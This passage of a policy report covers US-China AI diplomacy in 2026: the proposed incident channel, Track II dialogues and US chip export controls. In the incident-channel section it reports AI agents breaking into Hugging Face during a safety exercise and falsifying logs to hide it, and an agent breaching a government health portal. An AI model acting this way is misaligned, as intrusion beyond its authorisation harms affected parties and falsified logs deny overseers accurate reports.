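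| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "SI" instead of "AI" | Nothing |

The passages are so alike that officials almost certainly drafted them together, but they differ slightly on dates. A session in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. Zaobao's *白宫发布“公平与对等”对华关系事实清单* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the American list, renders the American phrase as "before November".

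The two governments did not agree on what to call the technology. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept using its own. The difference does no harm while Washington uses "SI" to mean AI in general, but it could if American officials later came to read "SI incident" literally, as an incident involving a system far more capable than people. They might then think the channel did not cover an ordinary AI agent breaking into a Chinese power company.

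Neither passage defines an incident, names the officials who would handle one, or gives a date for opening the channel. The trade items are much more specific. Both lists include a reciprocal tariff reduction on $30 billion of goods, and the American list also includes Chinese imports of at least 10 million tonnes of US coal in each of the next two years. Trump had not asked for much on AI. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that before the summit he said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is". Xi called for keeping AI under human control.

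### The missing November session

Shortly before the next leaders' meeting, in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides would use it to advance the dialogue. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November for about an hour. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not mention a dialogue session or the incident channel. As of early December, no public report shows that the promised November session took place or that the channel is operating.

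Officials may have met without announcing it, or the presidents' own conversation may have been the promised exchange, as The Korea Times had interpreted the American text in September. But both governments had an obvious reason to publicise a separate session. On the day of the summit, China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The lack of any similar announcement about AI makes a separate session fairly unlikely.

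The talks had already started about ten weeks later than Bessent predicted. A second delay would be weak evidence that the rivalry is hardening, because a shortage of staff could explain it as well as a loss of interest could.

### A spoken understanding about military decisions

The most substantial AI result of the Shenzhen meeting is known only from Bessent's account. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

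Bessent's two versions of the rule would have very different effects. If humans must be involved in every military decision, a missile defence system that picks its own targets in seconds might break the rule. If the rule covers only the launch of major operations, almost any existing force already complies, because a president or general orders the attack, even if software can do much of the rest. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean choosing each target or pressing a button when a machine recommends it.

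Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless rules clearly define which decisions humans must make. That pressure would be strong for Chinese commanders, because their military wants AI partly to decide faster than its opponents.

The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more military activity than the Lima statement of 2024, but either government could later deny or redefine it with almost no consequences. Both governments had published the Lima statement, so an official could quote it to hold the other side to it. Xi's published remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm it. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed a joint declaration in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay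 in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), so the leaders were willing to put some military promises in writing that day.

### What an incident channel would need

If an AI agent under test at an American laboratory escaped its limits and got into a Shanghai hospital's records, Chinese investigators might trace the intrusion to the United States and have to decide whether it was an attack. A working channel between the two governments would let an American official call first, explain what happened and say how the laboratory is stopping it.

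A second VOA article cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, in an article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that if a similar incident involved the United States and China, it is unclear how either would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

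The American call depends on arrangements that do not yet exist, because a government can pass on a warning only if the laboratory has told it about the incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require big AI companies to report serious incidents. The American executive order of June 2026 relies on voluntary cooperation. In China, according to Asia Society, many agencies have a part in AI policy but none is clearly in charge of evaluating the most advanced models.

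Officials would then have to decide whether the event counts. Triolo suggests one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, the Brookings fellow, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Australian breach would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold would give staff on each end regular practice but require many more awkward disclosures. If the threshold were high, years might pass before the first call, and the staff who took it would have no experience of doing so.

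Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel is much better suited to accidents, and perhaps to attacks by criminals, because a government that orders an attack will not report it and might even use the channel to pass the attack off as an accident. Sisson adds that anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly, so the people who answer the call need a way to contact them.

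They also need to understand what they are hearing, and Triolo expects the channel to need its own technical staff. The obvious place for the American staff is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has more experience testing advanced models than any other part of the government but has no regulatory power. According to Asia Society, the White House forced out CAISI's new director in April 2026 after four days, and officials reportedly told the center in June to stop publishing its evaluations for the time being.

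The hardest part may be proving to Beijing that the hospital break-in was an accident. Washington would probably have to share logs showing how the agent got in, and those logs might reveal a weakness that could be exploited at other hospitals, or what an unreleased model can do. If American officials withhold the logs, Chinese officials have only the Americans' word. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasts depends on how it protects sensitive information.

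### Judging whether talks are healthy

A dialogue is easier to judge by what its participants do than by how warmly they describe it. Useful signs include how often they meet, how senior they are, whether technical staff attend, whether the talks produce written results, and whether meetings continue after a shock.

| Test | 2024 talks | 2026 talks |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | One meeting | One reported exchange in September; no report of the November session |
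| Rank | A White House senior director, an acting envoy and a foreign ministry department | The Treasury secretary and a vice-premier, with AI also on the agenda of three presidential meetings |
| Technical staff | Sources disagree about the Americans; political officials on the Chinese side | No public list of participants |
| Written results | One sentence on nuclear weapons | Parallel texts creating a dialogue and promising a channel |
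| Survival of a shock | Lapsed when the US administration changed | Presidential meetings survived two shocks in November; the dialogue itself is untested |

The 2026 talks clearly involve a more senior American official than those of 2024. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes Bessent as the lead American official on relations with China, and he can take a problem straight to the president, which the 2024 envoys probably could not. But his staff is small, and the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI policy. Seniority is also easier to provide than staff or expertise, because a minister can raise AI for ten minutes at a meeting called to discuss tariffs. Keeping trained people on a channel for years is more like an instalment cost, so it is better evidence that a government means to use the channel.

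The 2024 talks and the September 2026 texts are more evenly matched in written results than they appear. The 2024 talks produced a sentence on substance but did not create an institution. The September 2026 texts set one up and promise a channel, but contain no shared view about any risk.

In November 2026, Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia after confirming a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, and the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The presidents met anyway, and Bessent said the Huang affair did not come up. This is good evidence that both men wanted to keep meeting, but little evidence about the AI dialogue, which may not have met at all.

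### The talks that China cancelled in 2022

A better-documented shock came in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. On 5 August China's foreign ministry cancelled three kinds of military talks and suspended climate talks and cooperation on drugs, crime and migration. All of these later resumed, some much sooner than others.

| Talks | When they resumed | Gap |
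|---|---|---|
| Climate | November 2022, when Biden and Xi agreed to restart them | 3 months |
| Defence policy | January 2024 | 17 months |
| Safety at sea | April 2024 | 20 months |
| Regional military commanders | September 2024 | 25 months |

The cancellation partly meets the test for a reversible measure, because an identifiable authority, the Chinese leadership, could undo it without changing a law. None of the gaps lasted close to the five years that would count as a durable breakdown. But the military talks did not resume quickly. Xi agreed to restore them only at the California summit in November 2023, which also led to the Geneva talks on AI.

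Resuming talks also could not undo all of the damage. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that Beijing had refused a call between the two defence chiefs. Talks resumed a year later, too late to help manage that crisis.

The two governments held no AI talks for 28 months between Geneva and New York, longer than any of the four gaps above, although neither had suspended them. One likely reason for the longer gap is that the military talks had established formats and counterparts to return to. The talks on safety at sea, for example, are based on a 1998 agreement. The AI channel had met only once, and on the American side it consisted mostly of two officials who had since left. The evidence is tentative with so few cases, but it suggests that neglect may be a bigger danger to the new dialogue than cancellation.

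### The military meetings of November 2026

Military officers from the two countries met twice in November, when the AI dialogue went quiet. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* reports that a working group on crisis communications and prevention met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. China's navy hosted the maritime safety group in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, overlapping with the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. The Americans came from Indo-Pacific Command, the Pacific Fleet, the air force, the coastguard and the Pentagon.

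These talks do well on most of the tests. They have names, dates and a known subject, and the participants do the work being discussed. The US command described the Shanghai sessions as talks "between operators" about unsafe encounters. The talks have also recovered from a serious shock, though slowly. A meeting of senior commanders in Canada in September 2026 ended another freeze of about two years at that level.

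The military talks have also not yet produced a written agreement. In the September list, Beijing announced that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Zaobao's summary of the American list does not mention it. The Korea Times reports slow progress since then, amid differing views within the US administration. Without evidence of something more, the delay is best read as a bureaucratic dispute, and the officers have kept meeting without the memorandum.

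None of these reports mentions AI as a subject of the military talks, but the maritime group already lets officers explain dangerous manoeuvres to people who can recognise them. An AI incident channel would have to do roughly the same for software incidents.

### Optimists, sceptics and the purpose of the talks

Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the September results as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", as quoted in AP's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. After the Beijing summit, an AI governance centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai had called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Chan is somewhat optimistic because he thinks Trump feels free to approve talks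 while confident that America is ahead. If so, a Chinese breakthrough could weaken American support for them.

Sceptics doubt that the two governments mean the same thing. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared the two accounts of the May summit and found that Washington emphasised deals and Beijing a doctrine. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Suspicion is also strong in China, where Asia Times found commentators who thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race, and who expected more controls to follow.

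Trump's remarks can be read as evidence of both rivalry and cooperation. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence (SI), according to VOA. The next day he said the two countries could work together on safeguards, and also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

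The disagreement is partly about what the talks are for. McGuire wants agreements that would probably place some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. MacCarthy and Schonander think this would require trust that does not exist. They propose regular meetings where technical experts share methods for testing models and reducing risks, without either side making its conduct conditional on concessions from the other. McGuire's plan would achieve more if it worked, since sharing methods does not oblige anyone to use them. But the expert meetings have fewer ways to fail and are closer to what some Chinese experts say they would accept. Cai Cuihong of Fudan, whose views AI Safety China summarises, supports mutual exchange on incident reporting and model evaluation but opposes China being "folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defines alone.

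Like McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept out of the AI talks. So far the two governments have done little to separate them. The only reported exchange of 2026 below the level of the presidents took place inside the trade negotiations, which Bessent and He lead. This means AI can be discussed whenever the two men meet, but also that any dispute over tariffs or chips could disrupt the dialogue. The trade truce now runs until 10 January 2027. If officials kept meeting about AI after it lapsed, that would be much better evidence of a healthy dialogue than anything either government said in Shenzhen.

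## Unofficial dialogues and scientific contact

After the Geneva meeting, the two governments held no talks on AI for 28 months, but experts from both countries kept meeting. Diplomats call such meetings Track II, meaning organised talks between people who do not represent their governments. Most participants are academics, retired officials and officers, or company staff, and a think tank or university usually hosts. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials join the experts, usually in a private capacity.

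### How a Track II dialogue works

Track II meetings are attractive mainly because nobody at them can commit a government to anything. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology who joined several in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, says in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that people speak more candidly when they don't have to reach a public consensus. R. David Edelman, a former US official interviewed in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), points out that governments can deny any connection with the results, take up the ideas they like and ignore the rest. Officials also get long studies that they have no time to write themselves.

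DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes an exercise from a series on military AI. Participants imagined that a weapon from one fictional country had killed a pilot from another, and that the first country blamed its algorithm. They quickly realized that nobody would believe this explanation. To have any chance of proving an accident, a country would need to have worked on safety standards and openness long beforehand. The group moved from general principles to standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents. The promised AI incident channel still lacks this kind of detail.

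The American members of that group met Pentagon officials before a session in Thailand in May 2024 and planned to meet them again afterwards. One of them, a former senior official, said participants could also debrief old colleagues over a beer. In China the connections are often more formal. The Carnegie Endowment names Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet, among the influential figures in the country's AI safety network. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, notes that close ties to government help Chinese experts influence policy but make it hard for foreigners to tell whether those experts are giving their own opinions.

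IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that experts at such meetings could spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or reveal capabilities they meant to keep private. The former official in the military series assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information, but did not mind because a report sent through Chinese intelligence would arrive faster.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

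The best-documented channel is between the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. People from Brookings approached Fu Ying at a Tsinghua conference in July 2019, and the first round took place that October. Two private foundations, Berggruen and Minderoo, have funded it. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defence, has led the American side in recent years. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, has taken part from the beginning.

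In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), members of both teams described the dialogue. Each side first wrote memos on how AI systems can fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, considered these especially valuable because they showed each side that the other understood the dangers. If each country believes the other is ignoring those dangers, both have a reason to cut corners. Later the two sides played war games, sometimes on mixed teams, about accidents that neither country would want. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of the games, said the two sides' different choices of scenario also showed what each feared most.

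Their main published result is a glossary of AI terms, first published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the teams compared how each government's agencies define a term rather than trying to write shared definitions. Misunderstandings over basic words are common. Participants in a separate dialogue on the digital economy found that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so two officials could agree to discuss AI safety and arrive with different subjects in mind. Members of the two delegations have also written about military AI, including in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

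The teams had held 11 rounds by January 2025, and *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had held 14 by June 2026. Both totals average about two rounds a year, so the dialogue did not slow down after the change of American administration or during the tariff fights of 2025. Ryan Hass of Brookings says progress was uneven, as some rounds seemed to achieve nothing and others brought sudden advances.

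### Other channels

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists from several countries and, unlike most Track II groups, issue public statements. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists meetings near Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025. China Focus also lists one in London. At the Beijing meeting, the scientists proposed "red lines" that AI developers should not cross. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, these include building systems that can copy or improve themselves without human control, seek power or deceive their creators. The Venice statement proposed requiring developers to show their own governments that their systems will not cross these lines.

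IDAIS participants are unusually prominent. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* records that Andrew Yao, the only winner in China of the Turing Award for computing, signed the first three statements, and that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, signed the Beijing and Venice statements.

Many of the same people also appear in other channels. Yao and Xue sit with Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley on the steering committee for the latest Singapore Consensus (lead writers Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a list of research priorities in AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, also has contributors based in both countries. Because of this overlap, counting channels exaggerates how many people are in contact. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a count by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, of 12 Track II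 dialogues between China and the West. If the same 30 people attended half of them, one round of travel restrictions could disrupt six dialogues.

| Channel | Meetings on record | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua | 14 rounds, October 2019 to June 2026 | Glossary; papers on military AI |
| IDAIS | Five since October 2023 | Public statements, including red lines |
| Digital economy dialogue | Eighth round in Beijing, October 2025 | Joint recommendations |
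| Singapore scientific exchange | April 2025 and May 2026 | Research priorities |
| Nuclear "fail-safe" dialogue | Two; a third planned for Beijing around October 2026 | Meeting summary |
| Military AI series | AI on the agenda since about 2018; Thailand, May 2024 | Draft standards for testing weapons, not published in 2024 |

The fail-safe dialogue is about preventing the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. NTI (2026) reports that the dialogue's American members were invited to a Track 1.5 arms control forum in Changsha, China, which is a small step closer to official talks.

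### Did the experts influence the governments?

Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part in the military series, told KPBS that the November 2024 Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" in Track II. Kahl more carefully said that his group had agreed on the principle and that Biden and Xi later endorsed it.

Brookings published the experts' agreement in April 2024, seven months before the presidents' declaration, but Washington was also asking Beijing directly for the same commitment. TechCentral reported in May 2024 that the State Department had pressed China and Russia to match its own declaration on human control. That summer a White House official said China had refused, according to GZERO Media. Fortune (2024) reported that China declined in September to sign a similarly worded declaration at a summit in Seoul.

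The Chinese government held out for months after Chinese experts had accepted the principle, so their agreement was not enough on its own. It may have reassured Chinese officials that the idea was not a trap, but the official lobbying may have done that too, and Xi may simply have wanted a result from his last meeting with Biden. The similar wording does not prove that the experts influenced the government, because American policy already used much the same language. Track II participants would also probably credit their own work whether or not it had mattered. Until an official describes using that work, or a document shows that it shaped the Chinese position, its influence is plausible, but it is certain only that the experts agreed first.

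Another case is much better documented, because the official who ran the policy has described how she used the channel. Sarah Beran was the top China official on the National Security Council after China cut off military talks in August 2022. She told KPBS that the Americans used Track II meetings to float ideas about how the military talks might resume, at what level and on which subjects, and then negotiated the matter officially. Because the ideas came from the government, the case shows that Track II can carry messages, but it doesn't show that independent experts changed anyone's mind.

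A claim about the 2023 summit in California falls between these two. An anonymous participant in the military series told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been on the presidents' list of results without Track II, because officials first had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject. The group's 2024 meetings with the Pentagon show how its ideas could have reached officials, but not that those ideas reached the people who planned the summit.

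Unofficial dialogues also have failures, which participants have less reason to mention. Jiang (2026) describes a Track II dialogue that warned about the danger of cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, and says its points did not make it into policy. By May 2024, the Brookings dialogue had held nine rounds and published advice for the official talks in Geneva. Hass nevertheless calls those talks "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Little of the experts' years of preparation seems to have reached the officials in the room.

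A China Focus essay explains that, in Washington, the experts who meet Chinese counterparts and those who brief Congress on AI belong to largely separate professional circles. It notes that there is no procedure for passing the glossary's definitions to the US agency that sets technical standards.

In October 2025, members of the digital economy dialogue asked both governments to start talks on AI safety, with a focus on compatible ways of testing models, and to agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2026). The governments have since announced talks, but many people wanted these, so the announcement is weak evidence that the dialogue influenced them. The proposed ban on cyberattacks against data centres is more distinctive, so its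 appearance in an official text would be stronger evidence of influence.

### Contact between scientists

Each of these dialogues involves a few dozen people. Far more scientists know one another through joint papers, study abroad and conferences, and this wider contact looks less healthy.

Researchers at American and Chinese institutions still write papers together. Wired magazine counted 141 such papers among the 5,290 at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, up from 134 of 4,497 in 2024. Their share fell from 3.0% to 2.7% because the total number of papers grew faster. Two years of data from one conference are too little to establish a trend.

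The number of Chinese students in the United States fell by more than a quarter, from about 372,000 in 2019–20 to about 266,000 in 2024–25, according to the Institute of International Education. These figures cover all subjects, and the pandemic caused part of the fall. U.S. policy has also been erratic. In May 2025 the State Department promised to revoke visas aggressively, including those of Chinese students in critical fields, but three months later Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome.

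Both governments make travel harder for AI specialists. Beijing has reportedly told leading AI figures to avoid the United States, and the members of the digital economy dialogue asked Washington to stop unjustified visa refusals for Chinese AI and semiconductor scholars. In March 2026, the NeurIPS organisers announced limits on papers from institutions under US sanctions, then narrowed them after protests in China.

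The United States and China signed their general agreement on science and technology in 1979. They let it lapse in August 2024, then renewed it that December for five years, but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies. The renewal suggests that both governments still wanted some scientific cooperation but no longer wanted it to include AI.

China Focus nevertheless finds that cooperation in the small field of AI governance research "intensified" while official cooperation broke down. Its evidence includes the Brookings–Tsinghua rounds, the IDAIS meetings, the 88 people from 11 countries who signed the first Singapore Consensus, and a workshop at Fudan University in March 2026. These events show that cooperation in the field did not collapse. But the essay lists institutions and meetings without measuring a trend, and it does not count the meetings that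 failed to take place or the joint papers the researchers wrote.

AI governance was also growing quickly everywhere, so almost any count of activity would have risen. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* cites a database in which Chinese papers on AI safety rose from a couple a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026. Most of that growth could be work by Chinese teams alone. If joint papers only tripled over the same period, the share of Chinese safety research done with foreigners would have fallen sharply.

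Xiao Qian, who knows the Chinese side well, is more pessimistic. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) writes that opportunities for direct contact between Chinese and American researchers have become "increasingly limited". Xiao wants researchers to be able to join such discussions without worrying that it will make later travel or exchanges harder. Xiao gives no figures either, and as an organiser of dialogues has a reason to stress the need for dialogue.

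Both accounts can be true, since senior experts with foundation funding can meet in Munich or Singapore while a doctoral student cannot get a visa for a conference. The evidence supports a modest version of the finding, in which organised dialogue on AI governance survived the gap in official talks and probably expanded, while ordinary contact between scientists probably became harder.

### Cheap to continue, slow to replace

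China Focus argues that climate cooperation depended on political sponsors and shrank when Trump withdrew support in his first term, while research cooperation survived because it did not need such sponsors. That independence also makes unofficial meetings a weak signal of what governments intend, since foundations pay for them, officials can disown them, and no president has to defend them to voters. Even two governments preparing for a long confrontation might allow them, if only to learn what the other side is thinking.

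The talks may continue simply because they cost so little, so a fifteenth Brookings–Tsinghua round is not good evidence of easing. An end to the talks would be more informative. A government that stopped its experts from attending would save almost no money and would lose a source of information, so it would need a strong political reason. Beijing probably has more direct control over attendance than Washington, which would make a sudden absence of Chinese experts especially significant. A single cancelled meeting could still have a non-political cause, such as a change in a foundation's priorities. Such a cause would be much less likely if several groups lost their Chinese or American members within the same few months.

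A lost network would also take a long time to replace. Meserole says the Brookings–Tsinghua teams published nothing for the first few years so that members could speak freely, and that dinners and private conversations did much to build trust. When the pandemic forced the meetings online, the members already knew one another. The teams' glossary appeared almost five years after the first round. Xiao notes that the five official nuclear powers published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions. A new AI dialogue could start from the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary and would probably move faster, but its members would still have to build trust.

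Officials could stop asking what the experts learn from unofficial dialogues, even if the experts keep meeting twice a year and publishing papers. KPBS reports that some participants find the Trump administration less engaged with Track II than earlier administrations were. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in an economic dialogue at CSIS, says such talks can buy time and prepare for official ones, but need some support from both governments to work.

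## US export controls on chips and computing

Export controls cost far more than unofficial meetings, because American companies lose sales in one of the world's largest chip markets. Washington has tightened and loosened the controls so often since 2022 that observers disagree about what they mean, even though their cost should make them a clear signal.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* traces the current effort to 2018, when the US government began trying to limit the advanced chips China can buy or make.

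### How a rule defines a restricted chip

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, and chips called graphics processing units (GPUs) can do many of them at once. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs, and cites experts who think the number could reach millions by 2030. Running the finished model for users also requires chips, so a country short of chips can train fewer models and serve fewer people.

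BIS cannot simply ban chips by name, because a manufacturer could sell a slightly different one. Its rules rely instead on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers the chip works on

If a chip handles numbers of several lengths, its highest TPP counts. In general, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs an export licence for China. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or 15,840, more than three times the limit.

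Since January 2026, BIS has decided case by case on applications to sell such a chip to China if its TPP is below 21,000 and it exchanges less than 6,500 gigabytes of data per second with its memory, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The H200 meets both conditions, with a memory speed of about 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200 does not qualify because its TPP is about 36,000.

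Companies design chips to stay within export limits. The 2022 rules restricted chips based partly on how fast they could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that BIS then replaced this test with one for performance density, which compares a chip's processing power with its size. Nvidia responded with the H20, a much weaker chip that met the new limits.

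### Four years of changes

| Date | Measure | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them | Tighter |
| 17 October 2023 | Performance density test; licences for many more countries | Tighter |
| 2 December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment; 140 entities blacklisted | Tighter |
| January 2025 | "Diffusion rule" requiring licences for advanced chips worldwide | Tighter, on paper |
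| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS declines to enforce the diffusion rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Washington agrees to license the H20 | Looser |
| 29 August 2025 | End of licence-free equipment supply to foreign-owned chip factories in China | Tighter |
| 29 September 2025 | Rule covering subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Suspension of the subsidiaries rule for a year, since extended | Looser |
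| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Looser |
| 31 May 2026 | Guidance on licences for the overseas units of Chinese companies | Tighter |
| 16 November 2026 | Rule on computing in third countries | Tighter |

The first three measures have a common purpose. According to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022), BIS said it wanted to restrict China's ability to build advanced military systems, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. BIS again cited Chinese military modernisation in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In December 2024, it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and said in its announcement that it aimed to "further impair" China's ability to make advanced chips.

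The record since January 2025 is much less consistent. In its last week, the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, which set chip quotas for many countries and controlled the export of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that the Trump administration dropped the rule just before companies had to comply. The rule mainly affected third countries, and BIS warned at the same time that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American law, so dropping it was hardly a concession to Beijing.

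The subsidiaries rule was aimed much more directly at Chinese companies. The Entity List names organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. Its restrictions had applied only to those organisations, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The new rule extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. BIS suspended the rule within weeks, after trade talks with China (Swanson, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025). The suspension was set to end on 9 November 2026 (BIS, 2025), but PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) records an extension.

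The H200 decision went further than the release of the H20. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a 25% fee. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Sellers must show that exports will not cause shortages for American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. The rule also caps sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States.

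### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could not freely buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began selling computing time to Chinese customers.

Washington responded with the rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which BIS released on 16 November and put into effect three days later. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the rule should stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

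The main control applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence for advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows that a data centre will give companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). The restricted countries are Macau and those under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The control also covers companies whose ultimate parent is from a restricted country, so a Chinese company could not avoid it by renting through a Singapore subsidiary.

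The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H200 chips, at 15,840 TPP each, or about 333 of the newer B200s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate of 750 H200s. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), calls the threshold notably low, because the diffusion rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

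Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the rule's provisions against evasion. Separate data centres count as one if their networks let them work as a single pool. The rule also covers a middleman from an unrestricted country who rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. Suppliers must obtain information on how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about any prohibited use.

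A Malaysian operator with 2,000 H200s would need a licence to rent them all to a Chinese AI laboratory, because their combined TPP is about 32 million. The requirement would apply even if the chips had arrived legally and would not move, and splitting them among three linked buildings would make no difference. An American operator would need the same licence, since WilmerHale finds no exception for American-run data centres.

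The rule's main exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses which products to show an online shopper. The data centre must provide the computing power only for that purpose, and the arrangement must be reported to BIS. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* adds that a system does not qualify if it includes an AI model that can generate new content. This could exclude some newer recommender systems, which build on language models.

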